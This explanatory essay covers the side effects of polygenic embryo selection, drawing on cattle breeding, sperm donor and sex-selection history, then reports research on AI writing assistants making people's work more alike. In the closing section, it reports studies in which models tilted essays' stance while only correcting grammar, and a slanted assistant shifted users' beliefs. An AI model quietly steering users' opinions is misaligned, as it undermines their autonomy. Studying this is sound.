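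Lencz and colleagues simulated a million couples who each chose the embryo at lowest risk of one disease, then measured the risk of a second disease that had a negative genetic correlation with the first. The scores explained 10% of the variation in liability for each disease. Such pairs of diseases are uncommon, and their correlation is typically about −0.1. At that correlation, choosing among five embryos raised the relative risk of the second disease by about 6% if its prevalence was 5% or less, and by about 3.5% if its prevalence was 20%. The most negative correlation they found in a database of published estimates was −0.3, between ulcerative colitis and chronic kidney disease. At −0.3, the relative increase was 22% for a second disease with a prevalence of 1%, and 11% for one with a prevalence of 20%.

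In relative terms, the target's risk always fell by more than the other disease's rose. But Lencz and colleagues gave both diseases the same prevalence. If the other disease is much more common than the target, selection can leave more people ill overall. Suppose parents select against a disease that affects 1% of people and halve the risk. That prevents 5 cases per 1,000 children. If a disease that affects 20% of people has a correlation of −0.1 with the first, its risk rises by 3.5% in relative terms, which adds 7 cases per 1,000. The parents may still be right to select, since the rarer disease could be far worse.

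*Embryo selection and economic discounting* (Metacelsus, 2026), a post by a prospective father who plans to use screening, argues that side effects on other diseases are usually beneficial, because variants that make an embryo less healthy generally hurt other traits too. Among the couple's embryos, those with a high risk of schizophrenia also tended to have a high risk of bipolar disorder. A few embryos from one couple can't establish a general rule, but the pattern fits what is known about many pairs of diseases. It fits schooling less well, since the variants that keep people in school also slightly raise the risk of both schizophrenia and bipolar disorder.

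The hoped-for side effects of intelligence, such as a longer life, may also be smaller than parents expect. *Science fictions* cites a study that used genetic variants to separate cause from association and found no effect of intelligence on mortality or cancer after accounting for education. If that is right, some of the health benefits used to argue that intelligence is an all-purpose good come from schooling, which children can get without embryo testing.

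### What the arithmetic assumes

The formula for an untargeted trait assumes that very many small effects add up without interacting, and that the variants in the score have the same average link to the second trait as the other variants that affect the target trait. It also assumes that the genetic correlation between the two traits is the same among siblings as in the whole population, which is doubtful for schooling. In the population, variants linked to longer schooling are also linked to lower body weight and less smoking. When researchers compared siblings, these correlations shrank toward zero, probably because family background explained much of the link. *Science fictions* notes that this could make side effects smaller than the population figures suggest. Personality may be an exception, because Schwaba and colleagues find that family environment distorts its genetic associations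 very little.

One result remains unexplained. In data from the UK Biobank, a large health study, genetic variants that raised IQ in the people who had them tended to go with lower IQ in those people's children, apart from any effect of inheriting the variants. The correlation between the two kinds of effect was −0.59. *Science fictions* suggests that this comes from an undetected distortion in the data rather than from variants that really have opposite effects. But most scores come from studies that can't separate a variant's effect on the person who has it from its effect through the parents, so a score may mix the two in unknown proportions, and some of its side effects might appear only in the next generation.

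### Schooling as a stand-in for intelligence

Researchers can measure years of schooling with one question, whereas an IQ test takes time and money. Studies of schooling are therefore much larger, which makes their results attractive for improving a score for intelligence. But people may stay in school because they are clever, diligent, eager to please, or happy to sit still. A score trained on schooling reflects all of these traits to the extent that genes influence them.

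The correlations with personality suggest that selecting on IQ would tend to make children slightly less conscientious, extraverted and agreeable, while selecting on schooling would tend to make them slightly more so. Two companies could both offer parents a "smarter" child but shift personality in opposite directions, if one built its score on IQ and the other on schooling.

The qualities that keep people in school also vary between societies. Porneso imagines building a score from the education of 16th-century women, almost none of whom had access to schooling, and says it would predict nothing about education today. A modern score comes from adults who went to school decades ago. If teachers and employers reward different qualities by the time today's embryos grow up, the gain in schooling may fade while the shifts in other traits remain.

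### Are the side effects too small to matter?

In an online forum debate about genetic enhancement, defenders noted that IQ and personality are weakly related, with most correlations below 0.3. At a correlation of 0.25, someone four standard deviations above average on IQ (rarer than one person in 30,000) would be expected to be one standard deviation above average on the other trait, a level that about one person in six reaches. That difference would be mild, though people might notice it. Choosing among ten embryos raises IQ by only about a quarter of a standard deviation, so the same rule predicts a shift of about 0.06 standard deviations in the other trait. The rule uses correlations between observed traits, whereas the effect of selection depends on genetic correlations, but the fuller calculation for conscientiousness gave a shift of almost the same size.

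Another argument is that very different sets of variants can produce the same IQ. Suppose IQ were the number of heads in 10,000 coin flips, which has a standard deviation of 50, and scientists could identify 1,000 of the coins, about 500 of which would show tails. Turning over any 150 of those 500 would raise IQ by three standard deviations. There are a huge number of ways to pick the 150, so one could look for a set that didn't change other traits. This argument applies better to editing genes than to choosing embryos, because a couple with ten embryos can only choose among ten fixed combinations of variants.

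Different couples will select different combinations of variants, so many of the accidental effects will go in opposite directions and cancel out when averaged over all their children. A genetic correlation describes the average effect that remains.

Defenders also point out that a selected embryo has an ordinary human genome, so researchers can look for side effects by studying adults who already have high scores. This works well if the researchers compare siblings, because otherwise they will mistake the effects of a privileged home for those of the score. It works less well for extreme scores, which few people have, and for traits that are difficult or expensive to measure.

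Critics worry most about those last traits. Nobody has a reliable score for wisdom, for example. If the variants that raise IQ also reduced wisdom, parents couldn't see the loss in an embryo report or weigh it in their decision. Kindness is a less clear-cut example, because personality questionnaires measure compassion as part of agreeableness. Its correlation of −0.10 with IQ implies a fall of only about 0.02 standard deviations. But Schwaba and colleagues caution that the standard personality traits leave some things out, such as humor.

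The formula limits how large an unseen side effect could be. A correlation can't exceed 1, so no other trait can move by more genetic standard deviations than the target does. With the IQ score above, another trait could move by at most 0.64 genetic standard deviations, or about 0.2 ordinary ones if it is as heritable as conscientiousness appears to be. A shift that large would require a far stronger correlation than any in the table, and researchers seem unlikely to have missed one in a trait they had measured at all well. The limit will rise as scores become more accurate, because the target and everything linked to it will move further.

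### Selecting on several scores at once

Parents can try to avoid a known side effect by selecting on both traits. They weight each trait's score by how much they care about it, add the results into one index, and choose the embryo with the highest total. Breeders use a formula to set the weights. *Phenotypic and genetic analysis of energy partitioning and feed efficiency*, a study of farmed salmon, gives the weights as b = P⁻¹Gv, where P describes how the measured traits vary together, G describes the genetic links between those traits and the breeder's goals, and v is the value the breeder puts on each goal.

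Selecting on more traits reduces the gain in each, because the embryo that is best overall is rarely the best on any one score. If two scores have correlation r and equal weight, the gain in each trait is √((1 + r)/2) times what it would be if parents selected on that trait alone.

| Correlation between the scores | Share of the gain each trait keeps |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 87% |
| 0 | 71% |
| −0.3 | 59% |
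| −0.5 | 50% |
| −1 | 0% |

When parents select for two traits at once, the gains shrink steadily as the correlation between the traits approaches −1. *Integer programming as a powerful tool for polyclonal selection*, a paper on grapevines, states that a strong negative correlation rules out any gain in either trait, but that is strictly true only at −1. Selecting for more traits also reduces the gain in each. With ten unrelated and equally weighted scores, each trait gains only 32% of what it would if selected alone.

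Parents give up much less of the gain in their target score by preventing a side effect than by pursuing a second goal. If they only want to keep the second score from changing, they still get √(1 − r²) of the gain, where r is the correlation between the two scores. Schooling and bipolar disorder have a correlation of 0.28, so if both scores were perfect, parents could avoid the extra bipolar risk and still get 96% of the gain in schooling.

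Parents who pick an embryo for more schooling can't yet fully avoid the accompanying increase in bipolar risk by holding the bipolar score steady, because that score misses much of the genetic risk. If it captured a third of the genetic influences, and the link with schooling were spread evenly among them, roughly two-thirds of the increase would remain. For a trait with no score, all of it would remain.

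Parents also have to decide how much weight to give each trait. A commenter on *The practical guide to superbabies* suggests first discarding any embryo that is worse than some other embryo on every trait the couple cares about, since no set of weights could make it the best choice. This works well for two unrelated traits, leaving about three of ten embryos on average, but with five unrelated traits it leaves about eight, so it rules out few embryos.

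Many parents will prefer a single number. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* (Cohn, Barlevy and Lázaro-Muñoz, 2026) reviewed 54 articles on the ethics of embryo screening and found two that suggested an overall health score to help parents with too much to weigh up. Metacelsus objects that current health scores weight heart disease heavily, even though a boy born in 2027 probably wouldn't develop it until middle age, when treatment may be much better. A couple that agrees can recalculate the index with different weights. Couples who accept the company's weights will all select in the same direction, so any trait genetically linked to the index will tend to shift the same way in their children.

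## What has happened when whole populations were selected in the same direction?

When few parents select, a side effect that is small for each selected child is even smaller on average across the population. In the earlier example, choosing the best of ten embryos for schooling raises a child's risk of bipolar disorder by 0.16 percentage points. The table applies this example to the 3.6 million children born in the United States each year.

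| Uptake | Extra cases per 100,000 births | Extra cases per year of US births |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.6 | 58 |
| 10% | 16 | 576 |
| 100% | 160 | 5,760 |

Without screening, about 1,000 of every 100,000 children would develop the disorder, and 10% uptake would raise that to 1,016. Statisticians could easily mistake a rise that small for a change in how doctors diagnose the illness.

The table covers one generation and today's scores. Genetic changes persist, so if the next generation selects in the same direction, the effects add up. If everyone selected, each generation would raise the average liability to bipolar disorder by about 0.056 standard deviations. After ten generations, or roughly 300 years, the risk would be nearly 4%. At 10% uptake, ten generations would have about the same effect as one at full uptake. Better scores would speed this up. With a perfect score for schooling,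 selection at 10% uptake would add about 40 cases per 100,000 births instead of 16. The calculation also leaves out any change in genetic variety.

Nobody has selected human embryos for ten generations, but farmers have come close with cattle.

### Forty years of breeding for milk

Dairy farmers mostly use artificial insemination, so thousands of them can buy semen from the same highly ranked bull. In the United States, the Department of Agriculture began publishing genetic evaluations in 1936, and for the next forty years they covered only milk and fat. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019) describes the result in Holsteins, the country's main dairy breed. Between 1964 and 2004, a cow's average annual milk yield rose by 79%, from 6,309 to 11,324 kilograms, and cows took about 30 days longer to conceive.

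Farms changed in many ways during those decades, so the trend alone doesn't show that breeding reduced fertility. But the University of Minnesota made a comparison that was closer to a controlled experiment than most evidence on selection over decades. In 1964 it stopped selecting one line of Holsteins and kept it under the same conditions as a line it continued to select for milk. Yield and fertility stayed the same in the unselected line, while both followed the national trend in the selected line.

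The genetic link behind the decline was fairly weak. *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production* cites a genetic correlation of −0.18 between protein yield and daughter pregnancy rate, the percentage of nonpregnant cows that conceive in each 21-day period. The correlation between IQ and conscientiousness is stronger, at −0.25. The weak link did harm in cattle because breeders selected hard for about eight generations. If every child for eight generations came from the best of ten embryos by today's IQ score, and the correlation and the amount of genetic variation stayed the same, conscientiousness would fall by about 0.4 ordinary standard deviations, compared with 0.05 after one generation. At 10% uptake, the fall over eight generations would be about 0.04. Eight human generations take some 240 years, so people would have a lot of time to notice the decline.

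Ma and colleagues looked for the cause in the cattle's DNA. Across some 60,000 genetic markers, effects on milk yield and pregnancy rate had a correlation of −0.27. (This isn't the genetic correlation between the traits, which is also negative.) In the regions that selection had changed, the correlation was −0.30 in those with known fertility genes and −0.21 in those without. Ma and colleagues conclude that some variants that reduce fertility spread because they lie near variants that increase milk. The difference between the two correlations is modest, and the comparison of the two Minnesota lines is much better evidence that selection was responsible. The evidence that immunity declined is weaker still, consisting of higher veterinary bills and changes near immune genes.

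Breeders let fertility fall for so long partly because American evaluations didn't include daughter pregnancy rate until 2003. Genes account for only about 4% of the variation in that rate, so it is hard to judge a bull's genetic merit from a few daughters. *Estimation of Genetic Parameters for Female Fertility Traits* reports that researchers also struggled to find a measure that didn't depend on how farmers managed their herds. Some farmers recorded every insemination and others only the last one. Parents choosing embryos would have the same difficulty with any trait that is expensive to measure and that no company scores.

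### The repair, and what it cost

Breeders fixed much of the problem by changing what they selected for. Denmark, Finland and Sweden have included fertility in their index since 1994, and *Variance components and correlations of female fertility traits in Chinese Holstein population* reports that the genetic trend for fertility in Nordic Holsteins then rose. Most countries have since added fertility to their indexes too. *New composite traits for joint improvement of milk and fertility trait* says only that this slowed the decline, and adds that breeders can find bulls that are good for both milk and fertility.

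In January 2009, American breeders got their first official genomic evaluations, which score an animal from its DNA, so they no longer had to wait years for a bull's daughters to produce milk before judging him. Within a few years, according to *Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle*, most matings were to bulls that had only a genomic evaluation. Traits with low heritability gained the most, and *Assessment of Genetic and Health Management of Tunisian Holstein Dairy Herds* lists daughter pregnancy rate among the traits that responded most dramatically. Breeders repaired the damage to this untargeted trait while still using their shared score.

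Genetic variety, however, declined. *Inbreeding and runs of homozygosity before and after genomic selection* measured how much of the genome in North American Holsteins consists of long stretches that are identical on both copies of a chromosome, a sign that the parents shared ancestors. The average share rose from 12% in 2011 to 15% in 2016. The generation interval had fallen to about three years, so inbreeding was rising by about 1.8 percentage points per generation.

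Geneticists convert such rates into an effective population size, the number of randomly mating animals that would lose variety equally fast. It is roughly 1 divided by twice the rise per generation. Here that gives 1/(2 × 0.018), or about 28, for a breed with millions of cows. This figure is only a rough guide because it covers just five years and the generation interval was still changing.

Faster genetic progress did not always come with faster inbreeding. *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain* reports that inbreeding in French Holsteins rose by 0.08 percentage points a year before genomic selection and by 0.55 a year after it was introduced. The rate showed no clear change in two other French breeds, Montbéliarde and Normande, although their genetic progress also sped up.

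Even universal embryo screening would reduce genetic variety far more slowly than cattle breeding did, because every couple that has children still passes on its own DNA, whatever the score, and no parent has nearly as many offspring as a popular bull. Cattle breeding is a better guide to what happens to untargeted traits, because the same formula applies whether people choose bulls or embryos.

### One father, many families

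Popular bulls can also spread a single harmful variant. *Identification of a nonsense mutation in APAF1* (Adams, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2016) traced one to Pawnee Farm Arlinda Chief, a bull born in 1962 who had more than 16,000 daughters. *A Review of Selected Genes with Known Effects on Performance and Health* reports that he also had 500,000 granddaughters and 2 million great-granddaughters. A cow with one copy of the variant is healthy, but an embryo with two copies dies. *Selected Monogenic Genetic Diseases in Holstein Cattle* estimates that over 35 years the variant caused 525,000 spontaneous abortions and cost the dairy industry $420 million.

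Breeders could miss this because it caused so few losses. At one time about 8% of Holsteins carried the variant. With random mating, both parents would be carriers in 0.64% of matings, and a quarter of those embryos would inherit two copies. That is one lost pregnancy in 625, which no farmer would notice among the pregnancies that fail for other reasons. By 2015, after breeders had started selecting against the variant, about 2% of cattle carried it, and the same calculation gives one loss in 10,000.

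The harm rises with the square of the number of carriers, so the first farmers to use Chief lost almost nothing. Like the immune variants in the crowding example, his variant became harmful only when many other farmers had also chosen him. Ag Proud's *Genetic mutation from one bull caused loss of 500,000 calves* reports an estimate that his genes still brought in about $30 billion worth of extra milk, about 70 times what the variant cost.

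A similar problem has occurred on a smaller scale in human sperm donation. A Danish student began donating in 2005, and the European Sperm Bank supplied his sperm to 67 clinics in 14 countries. EBU's *Donor 7069* (2025), an investigation by European public broadcasters, counted at least 197 children. Requena (2026), in *La historia de Julie, sobreviviente de cáncer tras heredar la mutación genética*, puts the number at 210. Up to 20% of his sperm carried a harmful variant of TP53, a gene that protects against tumors. He passed every medical check because the variant was in some of his sperm but not in the rest of his body.

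Children who inherit the variant have up to a 90% chance of developing cancer in their lifetimes, according to Euronews (2025). Of the first 67 children known to doctors, 23 had the variant and ten already had cancer. If at most a fifth of the donor's sperm carried it, we would expect no more than about 13 of the 67 to inherit it, so doctors had probably found the affected families first.

Clients could not see how many others had picked the same donor. Belgium allows six families per donor, but 38 women had children there with his sperm. Lower prices also encourage clients to share donors. EBU found that ten straws of sperm cost just over €6,000 from a donor with no family limit and €39,000 from one reserved for a single family.

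The number of children per donor doesn't change the risk to any one recipient, or how common genetic conditions are in the population, according to a July 2026 position paper from ESHRE, the European Society of Human Reproduction and Embryology. Suppose, to invent a figure, that one donor in 1,000 has a hidden variant like this one. Spreading the same births over ten times as many donors would, on average, leave the number of affected children unchanged, because more donors would have the variant but each would have fewer children. As with the employers who share an algorithm, concentration changes how the harm is spread but not its expected amount.

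ESHRE's argument works for a variant that does harm in a single copy. A variant like Chief's does more damage when a donor's descendants have children with each other. Cattle breeders mated Chief's descendants together for decades, but in models of human donation, half-siblings are very unlikely to have children together. ESHRE still wants a limit of 50 families per donor in the European Union, falling eventually to 15 or fewer, mainly because people can find it distressing to discover scores of half-siblings. It also sees a genetic benefit in spreading a donor's use over time, since a problem may emerge before the donor reaches the limit.

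In September 2026, The Brussels Times' *Genetic issues and broken legal limits* reported on another Danish donor, whose sperm carried a genetic variant likely to cause disease in blood vessels and other organs. A different sperm bank had sent his sperm to 24 countries, and 53 children in Belgium had been conceived with it.

A flawed embryo score could give every customer the same false reassurance, as the sperm bank's checks did, although it cannot give 200 families the same father. A single wrong weight would usually do little damage, because each common variant has such a small effect.

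### Choosing sons

In the 1980s, ultrasound began to let parents in parts of Asia learn a fetus's sex early enough to abort it. Many families had wanted sons long before that, and some kept having children until they had one. That practice makes families with girls larger, but it hardly changes the overall ratio of boys to girls, because each new baby is still about equally likely to be a boy or a girl. When parents use ultrasound and abortion to act on the same wish, the proportion of boys rises.

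Without selection, about 105 boys are born for every 100 girls. Kashyap and Villavicencio (2016), in *The Dynamics of Son Preference, Technology Diffusion, and Fertility Decline*, note that the ratio rose sharply in countries including China, India, South Korea and Vietnam, usually within a decade. They model the rise as the result of a wish for sons, the spread of sex-selection technology, and smaller families, which give parents fewer chances to have a boy. *Sex selection and non‐invasive prenatal testing* attributes 40 to 50% of the rise in China since the 1980s to access to ultrasound. China's ratio had begun to fall by the time of that review, but was still 114.5 boys per 100 girls.

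At a ratio of 114.5 boys to 100 girls, about one expected girl in twelve was never born, because 114.5 boys would normally be accompanied by about 109 girls. If one couple in twelve chose the best of ten embryos using today's genetic scores for IQ, the average IQ of all children would rise by only 0.3 points. Sex selection changed populations quickly because ultrasound is cheap, works in an ordinary pregnancy and identifies sex almost perfectly, none of which is true of embryo scores.

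Estimates of the total number of missing female births vary. *Is sex ratio at birth an appropriate measure of prenatal sex selection?* gives more than 30 million since the 1980s, including 1.7 million in 2015. *Cultural and Social Bias Leading to Prenatal Sex Selection* gives 23.1 million up to 2017, including 10.6 million in India. Some of the uncertainty comes from the choice of a normal sex ratio, which could be anywhere from 102 to 106 boys per 100 girls. Over that range, a ratio of 114.5 implies that 7 to 11% of expected girls are missing.

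Families who each wanted a son together produced a shortage of women that none of them wanted. If boys and girls survive equally and everyone looks for a partner of the opposite sex and the same age, a ratio of 114.5 boys born per 100 girls would leave about 13% of men without a partner, compared with 5% at the natural ratio. Men whose parents did not choose their sex would face the same shortage. The imbalance could correct itself if the shortage made parents value daughters more, but the shortage appears about twenty years after the births that cause it.

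South Korea's ratio climbed in the early 1990s and has since returned to normal. The reason is unclear. *Old Habits Die Hard?* mentions a theory that skewed ratios decline once a country has completed its transition to small families, but it also describes a preference for sons that lingered in South Korea while the ratio was normalizing. It is also unclear how much laws achieve. Some researchers take rising ratios in countries with restrictions as proof that the restrictions failed, while others think the ratios would have risen further without them. Researchers can't settle this because they have no human control group comparable to Minnesota's unselected cows.

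A skewed sex ratio is also easier to undo than a genetic shift. When parents stop selecting for sons, the next births return to the natural ratio, though the older generations still have a shortage of women. If parents stopped selecting for schooling, the shift in bipolar risk would stay in the population until natural or deliberate selection removed it.

### From choosing embryos to editing them

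*Heritable polygenic editing* cites a calculation that moving a trait by one standard deviation through embryo selection would take tens of thousands of embryos per couple. Editing could go much further in one generation. Changing the ten variants that matter most for a disease, if all were known and editable, would cut lifetime risk from 10% to 0.2% for type 2 diabetes and from 6% to 0.1% for coronary artery disease. According to the paper, edits on this scale are probably about thirty years away, if they ever become practical. D'Agostino writes that Columbia University researchers reported in June 2026 that they had edited early human embryos with far less chromosome damage than in earlier experiments, but the method isn't ready for use in reproduction.

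If 1% of people had edited genomes, even a fall of five standard deviations in their LDL cholesterol would lower the population average by only 0.05 standard deviations. But inequality in disease risk could grow. In simulations, it rises at first as more people have edited genomes, and falls below its starting level only after more than half the population has them.

*Heritable polygenic editing* also gives reasons to expect harm to other traits, particularly if people select in one direction for generations. A variant that raises the risk of a disease may be common because it does something useful in another tissue or at another stage of life. Variants with large effects tend to be rare, which suggests that natural selection has been removing them and that large changes are usually harmful. Some traits may also work best near their present average, so moving far from it could reduce health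 or fertility. These arguments are weaker than they may sound, because a variant that helped people survive in the past may not help them now.

One proposed safeguard is to create only combinations of variants that already occur in people, but some of these combinations are too rare for anyone to learn whether they have side effects. According to the analysis, an estimated one person in two billion, or about four people alive today, has all ten protective variants for Alzheimer's disease. Embryo selection is safer in this respect because it produces ordinary combinations of the parents' DNA.

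A mistake in the list of edits would also affect everyone who used it. If the two most important of the ten heart-disease variants turned out to have no effect on the disease, editing would divide the risk by 9.5 instead of 32. Every edited person would then carry the same two useless changes, along with any other effects of those changes.

*Heritable polygenic editing* considers the worry about lost genetic variety mostly unfounded. Tens of thousands of places in the genome influence the traits it examines, and large reductions in risk would require changing only a few of them. Christopher Gyngell, one of its authors, had earlier helped argue that parents' choices could leave a population vulnerable to epidemics. He and his coauthors now argue that modern societies fight epidemics with science more than with genetic diversity, and that editing might even provide resistance.

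The cattle results suggest some caution about using genome-wide variety as the test. After forty years of selection, none of the variants that Ma and colleagues examined had become universal, yet variety fell significantly in a cluster of genes that helps the immune system recognize infections. A population can stay diverse across most of its genome and still become uniform in the few places that matter for a particular disease. Editing the same variants in most children could cause such uniformity within a generation, while choosing among each couple's embryos would take far longer.

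## Does writing and thinking with the same AI make people's work more alike?

People who share a writing assistant can end up choosing the same thing, whereas couples selecting embryos each choose among their own. In experiments, people's work tends to become more alike when the assistant supplies the ideas. When people bring their own ideas and the assistant helps express them, their wording becomes more similar but their ideas mostly stay varied.

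### Why many people get similar suggestions

A language model produces text by estimating how likely each possible next word is and picking from the likelier ones. It first learns these probabilities from an enormous collection of writing. Developers then tune it on feedback: people score sample answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more likely. In a common form of tuning, the ideal result is that each answer's new probability is proportional to

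original probability × e^(r/β),

where r is the answer's score and β sets how closely the tuned model must stick to the original.

Suppose an untuned model, asked for a metaphor about time, offers a river, a thief and a fire equally often (the numbers in this example are invented). Raters slightly prefer the river, giving it 0.8 and the other two 0.7, and β is 0.05. After tuning, the river is e², or about 7.4, times as likely as either of the others, and its share rises from 33% to 79%. Two users who each accept the first suggestion now get the same metaphor 64% of the time, up from 33%.

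Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found a related problem. The programs that stand in for raters during tuning agree less well with people when people think the answers are about equally good, so tuning may favor one answer over others that people like just as much. (Part of that drop is unavoidable, because correlations shrink whenever the scores hardly differ.)

How much of this reaches the finished work depends on what users leave the model to decide. If a user asks for a metaphor about time, the model chooses the metaphor, but if the user asks for help with the sentence "time is a landlord", the model chooses only the phrasing. Even a detailed request leaves the model hundreds of small choices, such as how to begin and where to break the paragraphs.

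### How alike are the models' answers?

Jiang and colleagues put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and report detailed results for 25, each of which answered every request 50 times. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. They then scored the similarity of pairs of answers, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction and unrelated texts score near 0. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8.

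Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a line of iPhone cases. So people who use competing assistants may still get much the same suggestions. Jiang and colleagues did not establish the cause, which could be shared training data, similar tuning, or training on one another's output.

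Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these figures exaggerate the problem, because any two sensible answers to the same question share a subject and a vocabulary. Pairs of answers that expressed different ideas still scored above 0.8 in 20 to 32% of cases. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains.

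Counting the ideas themselves gives a result that is harder to dismiss. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models, and 80.5% of the metaphors compared time to a river. The share was 90.2% in 2,150 answers from 43 of the models that Jiang and colleagues had tested. But people have made this comparison since Heraclitus, and neither team measured how often people would make it today.

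Moon, Green and Kushlev (2025) analyzed 2,200 college admissions essays and found that each additional human essay contributed more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay, according to *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026).

### The first experiments with writers

Writers who receive similar suggestions from an AI may produce more similar work, even though they can reject or rewrite the suggestions. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser tested this in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024) by giving some writers story ideas from a language model. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* that evaluators found the assisted stories more creative individually, but that the stories were more similar to one another.

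In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) had people write essays of about 300 words on ten topics from a *New York Times* series for students, such as the most important things students learn at school. Some wrote alone, some with a basic language model, and some with InstructGPT, a model tuned on human feedback. Those using a model could accept, edit or reject each suggestion. Inoshita and colleagues report that writing with InstructGPT made different authors' essays more similar and reduced the variety of both words and content. The loss appeared with the tuned model, which is consistent with feedback training being part of the cause.

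In a third early experiment, on brainstorming (Anderson, Shah and Kreminski, 2024), people who used ChatGPT each came up with more ideas, but the group's ideas were more alike because ChatGPT had given similar ones to different people.

Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, objects that this kind of research seldom distinguishes wording from ideas. Two essays can make the same point in different words, or opposite points in similar words. Later experiments have come closer to separating wording from ideas.

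### Who supplies the idea?

Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate or sustain*, asked 644 people to write metaphors in English for four experiences, such as sitting through the most boring class they had ever had, and to briefly explain each metaphor. One group wrote alone. A second group first saw five suggested metaphors with explanations from GPT-4o. A third wrote their own metaphors and then saw five suggested explanations. About half of the writers were not native English speakers.

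The table gives the average similarity between each metaphor and the center of all the others in its group, so a higher number means less variety.

| Writers | No AI | AI suggests metaphors | AI suggests explanations only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Native speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

Metaphors became more alike when the AI suggested them, but their similarity hardly changed when it suggested only explanations. The second result is to be expected, since writers in that group had chosen their metaphors before the AI offered anything. But when Dong and Yakura compared metaphors and explanations together, the answers in both AI groups were more alike than those of people who wrote alone. The assistant had moved the wording toward a common style even when the ideas were the writers' own.

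Non-native speakers produced more varied metaphors than native speakers when both wrote alone. When both used AI suggestions, the gap was too small to detect, though the experiment couldn't establish that it had shrunk.

People who received AI suggestions still wrote far more varied metaphors than the AI did. Dong and Yakura had three models each simulate every participant, and every simulated group was less varied than every human one. On the scale in the table, AI suggestions reduced variety by roughly a third of the gap between unaided writing and the most varied simulated group at standard settings.

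Each writer still had a reason to take the suggestions. Independent readers, who didn't know which writers had AI suggestions, rated metaphors from the AI-suggestion group as more apt and better explained. Native speakers' metaphors also seemed more novel, and the weakest ones improved the most. As with selecting for height, a choice that helps the individual can leave the group worse off if the group values variety.

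Li and colleagues gave the AI more opportunity to override people's ideas. Each story passed through six stages: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. A different person or a fresh copy of GPT-4 Turbo handled each stage. On a measure of variety where 0 means identical stories, those written entirely by people scored 0.53 and those written entirely by AI scored 0.19. Two of the AI stories, produced independently, were about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for the loss of his daughter. Readers rated the AI stories as more creative than the human ones, at 5.10 out of 7 compared with 4.35.

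The stories were more varied when a person wrote the plan and the AI did everything else, and readers found them as creative as the all-AI stories. The added variety remained through all the later AI stages. Stories revised by a person were also more varied, but readers rated them as less creative. When a person wrote the draft from an AI plan, this added much less variety, presumably because the AI had already decided what the story was about.

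### What rewriting does to structure and opinions

Many people write a draft themselves and ask an assistant to improve it. Inoshita and colleagues simulated this by having GPT-5-mini rewrite 1,375 student essays under three different instructions. A stronger model, GPT-5, then scored every version from 1 to 5 on several structural features.

The essays converged most in how well their paragraphs connected, with the variance of that score falling by 68 to 78%. When the instruction was simply to improve the essay, the average score of the weakest third rose from 2.09 to 4.07, and that of the strongest third from 3.49 to 4.12. A teacher might welcome this convergence, because it comes mostly from weak essays catching up.

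Asking the model simply to improve the essay cut the variance in scores for depth of argument by 47%, while asking for stronger arguments and counterarguments raised it by 89%. Scores for the number of viewpoints, and for how well the essay combined them, also became somewhat more spread out. But scores can spread out while many of the essays become more alike, as would happen if the model added the same three counterarguments to half the essays and none to the rest. The students also took no part in the revisions, and they might have rejected some of the changes.

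*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared revisions by people and by models. In 2021, before ChatGPT, students had written 86 essays about self-driving cars, which they then revised after comments from an expert. Three models revised the same first drafts using the same comments. The students had made small changes in many directions, while the models made larger changes that mostly went in the same direction, whichever model did the editing. The models also tended to make the essays more favorable to self-driving cars.

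This sometimes happened even when the AI was told only to correct the grammar. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars." In the corrected version, America was not ready until it could introduce them efficiently.

In a separate trial, 100 Americans wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use GPT-4o-mini. About half of the 55 relied on it heavily. The share of neutral essays was 69% higher among these heavy users than among people without AI. The heavy users also felt their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as the others were. The trial randomly assigned access to the model, but people chose how much to use it, so those without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write.

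An essay's argument can also differ from its author's beliefs. An earlier experiment by Jakesch and colleagues gives better evidence about beliefs. The researchers gave 1,506 people a writing assistant that favored one side of a debate, and it changed both what people wrote and what they later said they believed (described in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026). They slanted the assistant deliberately, but an accidental slant in a popular assistant would also push its users in the same direction as one another.

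Peer review is an example from outside the laboratory. Abdulhai and colleagues examined about 9,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference. Each paper had one review by a person and one that detection software attributed to AI. The AI reviews gave scores a full point higher on average and put less weight on clarity and significance. Differences in paper quality can't explain the gap, because both reviews were of the same paper. But reviewers who hand the job to an AI might be more lenient even without it.

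### What has happened to published writing?

In *The shrinking landscape of linguistic diversity in the age of large language models* (2026), Sourati and colleagues looked for convergence on a much larger scale, analyzing 880,000 texts. According to Burtch, differences in writing style have generally narrowed across social media, news and scientific writing since ChatGPT's release. Kosch and colleagues report that the core content of the texts stayed the same.

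The direction of the change may matter as much as its size. Agarwal and colleagues (2025), cited by Abdulhai and colleagues, found that AI assistance pulls prose toward Western styles in cross-cultural settings. Some writers would therefore lose much more of their usual style than others. If the non-native speakers in the metaphor experiment are typical, this would also reduce a source of variety.

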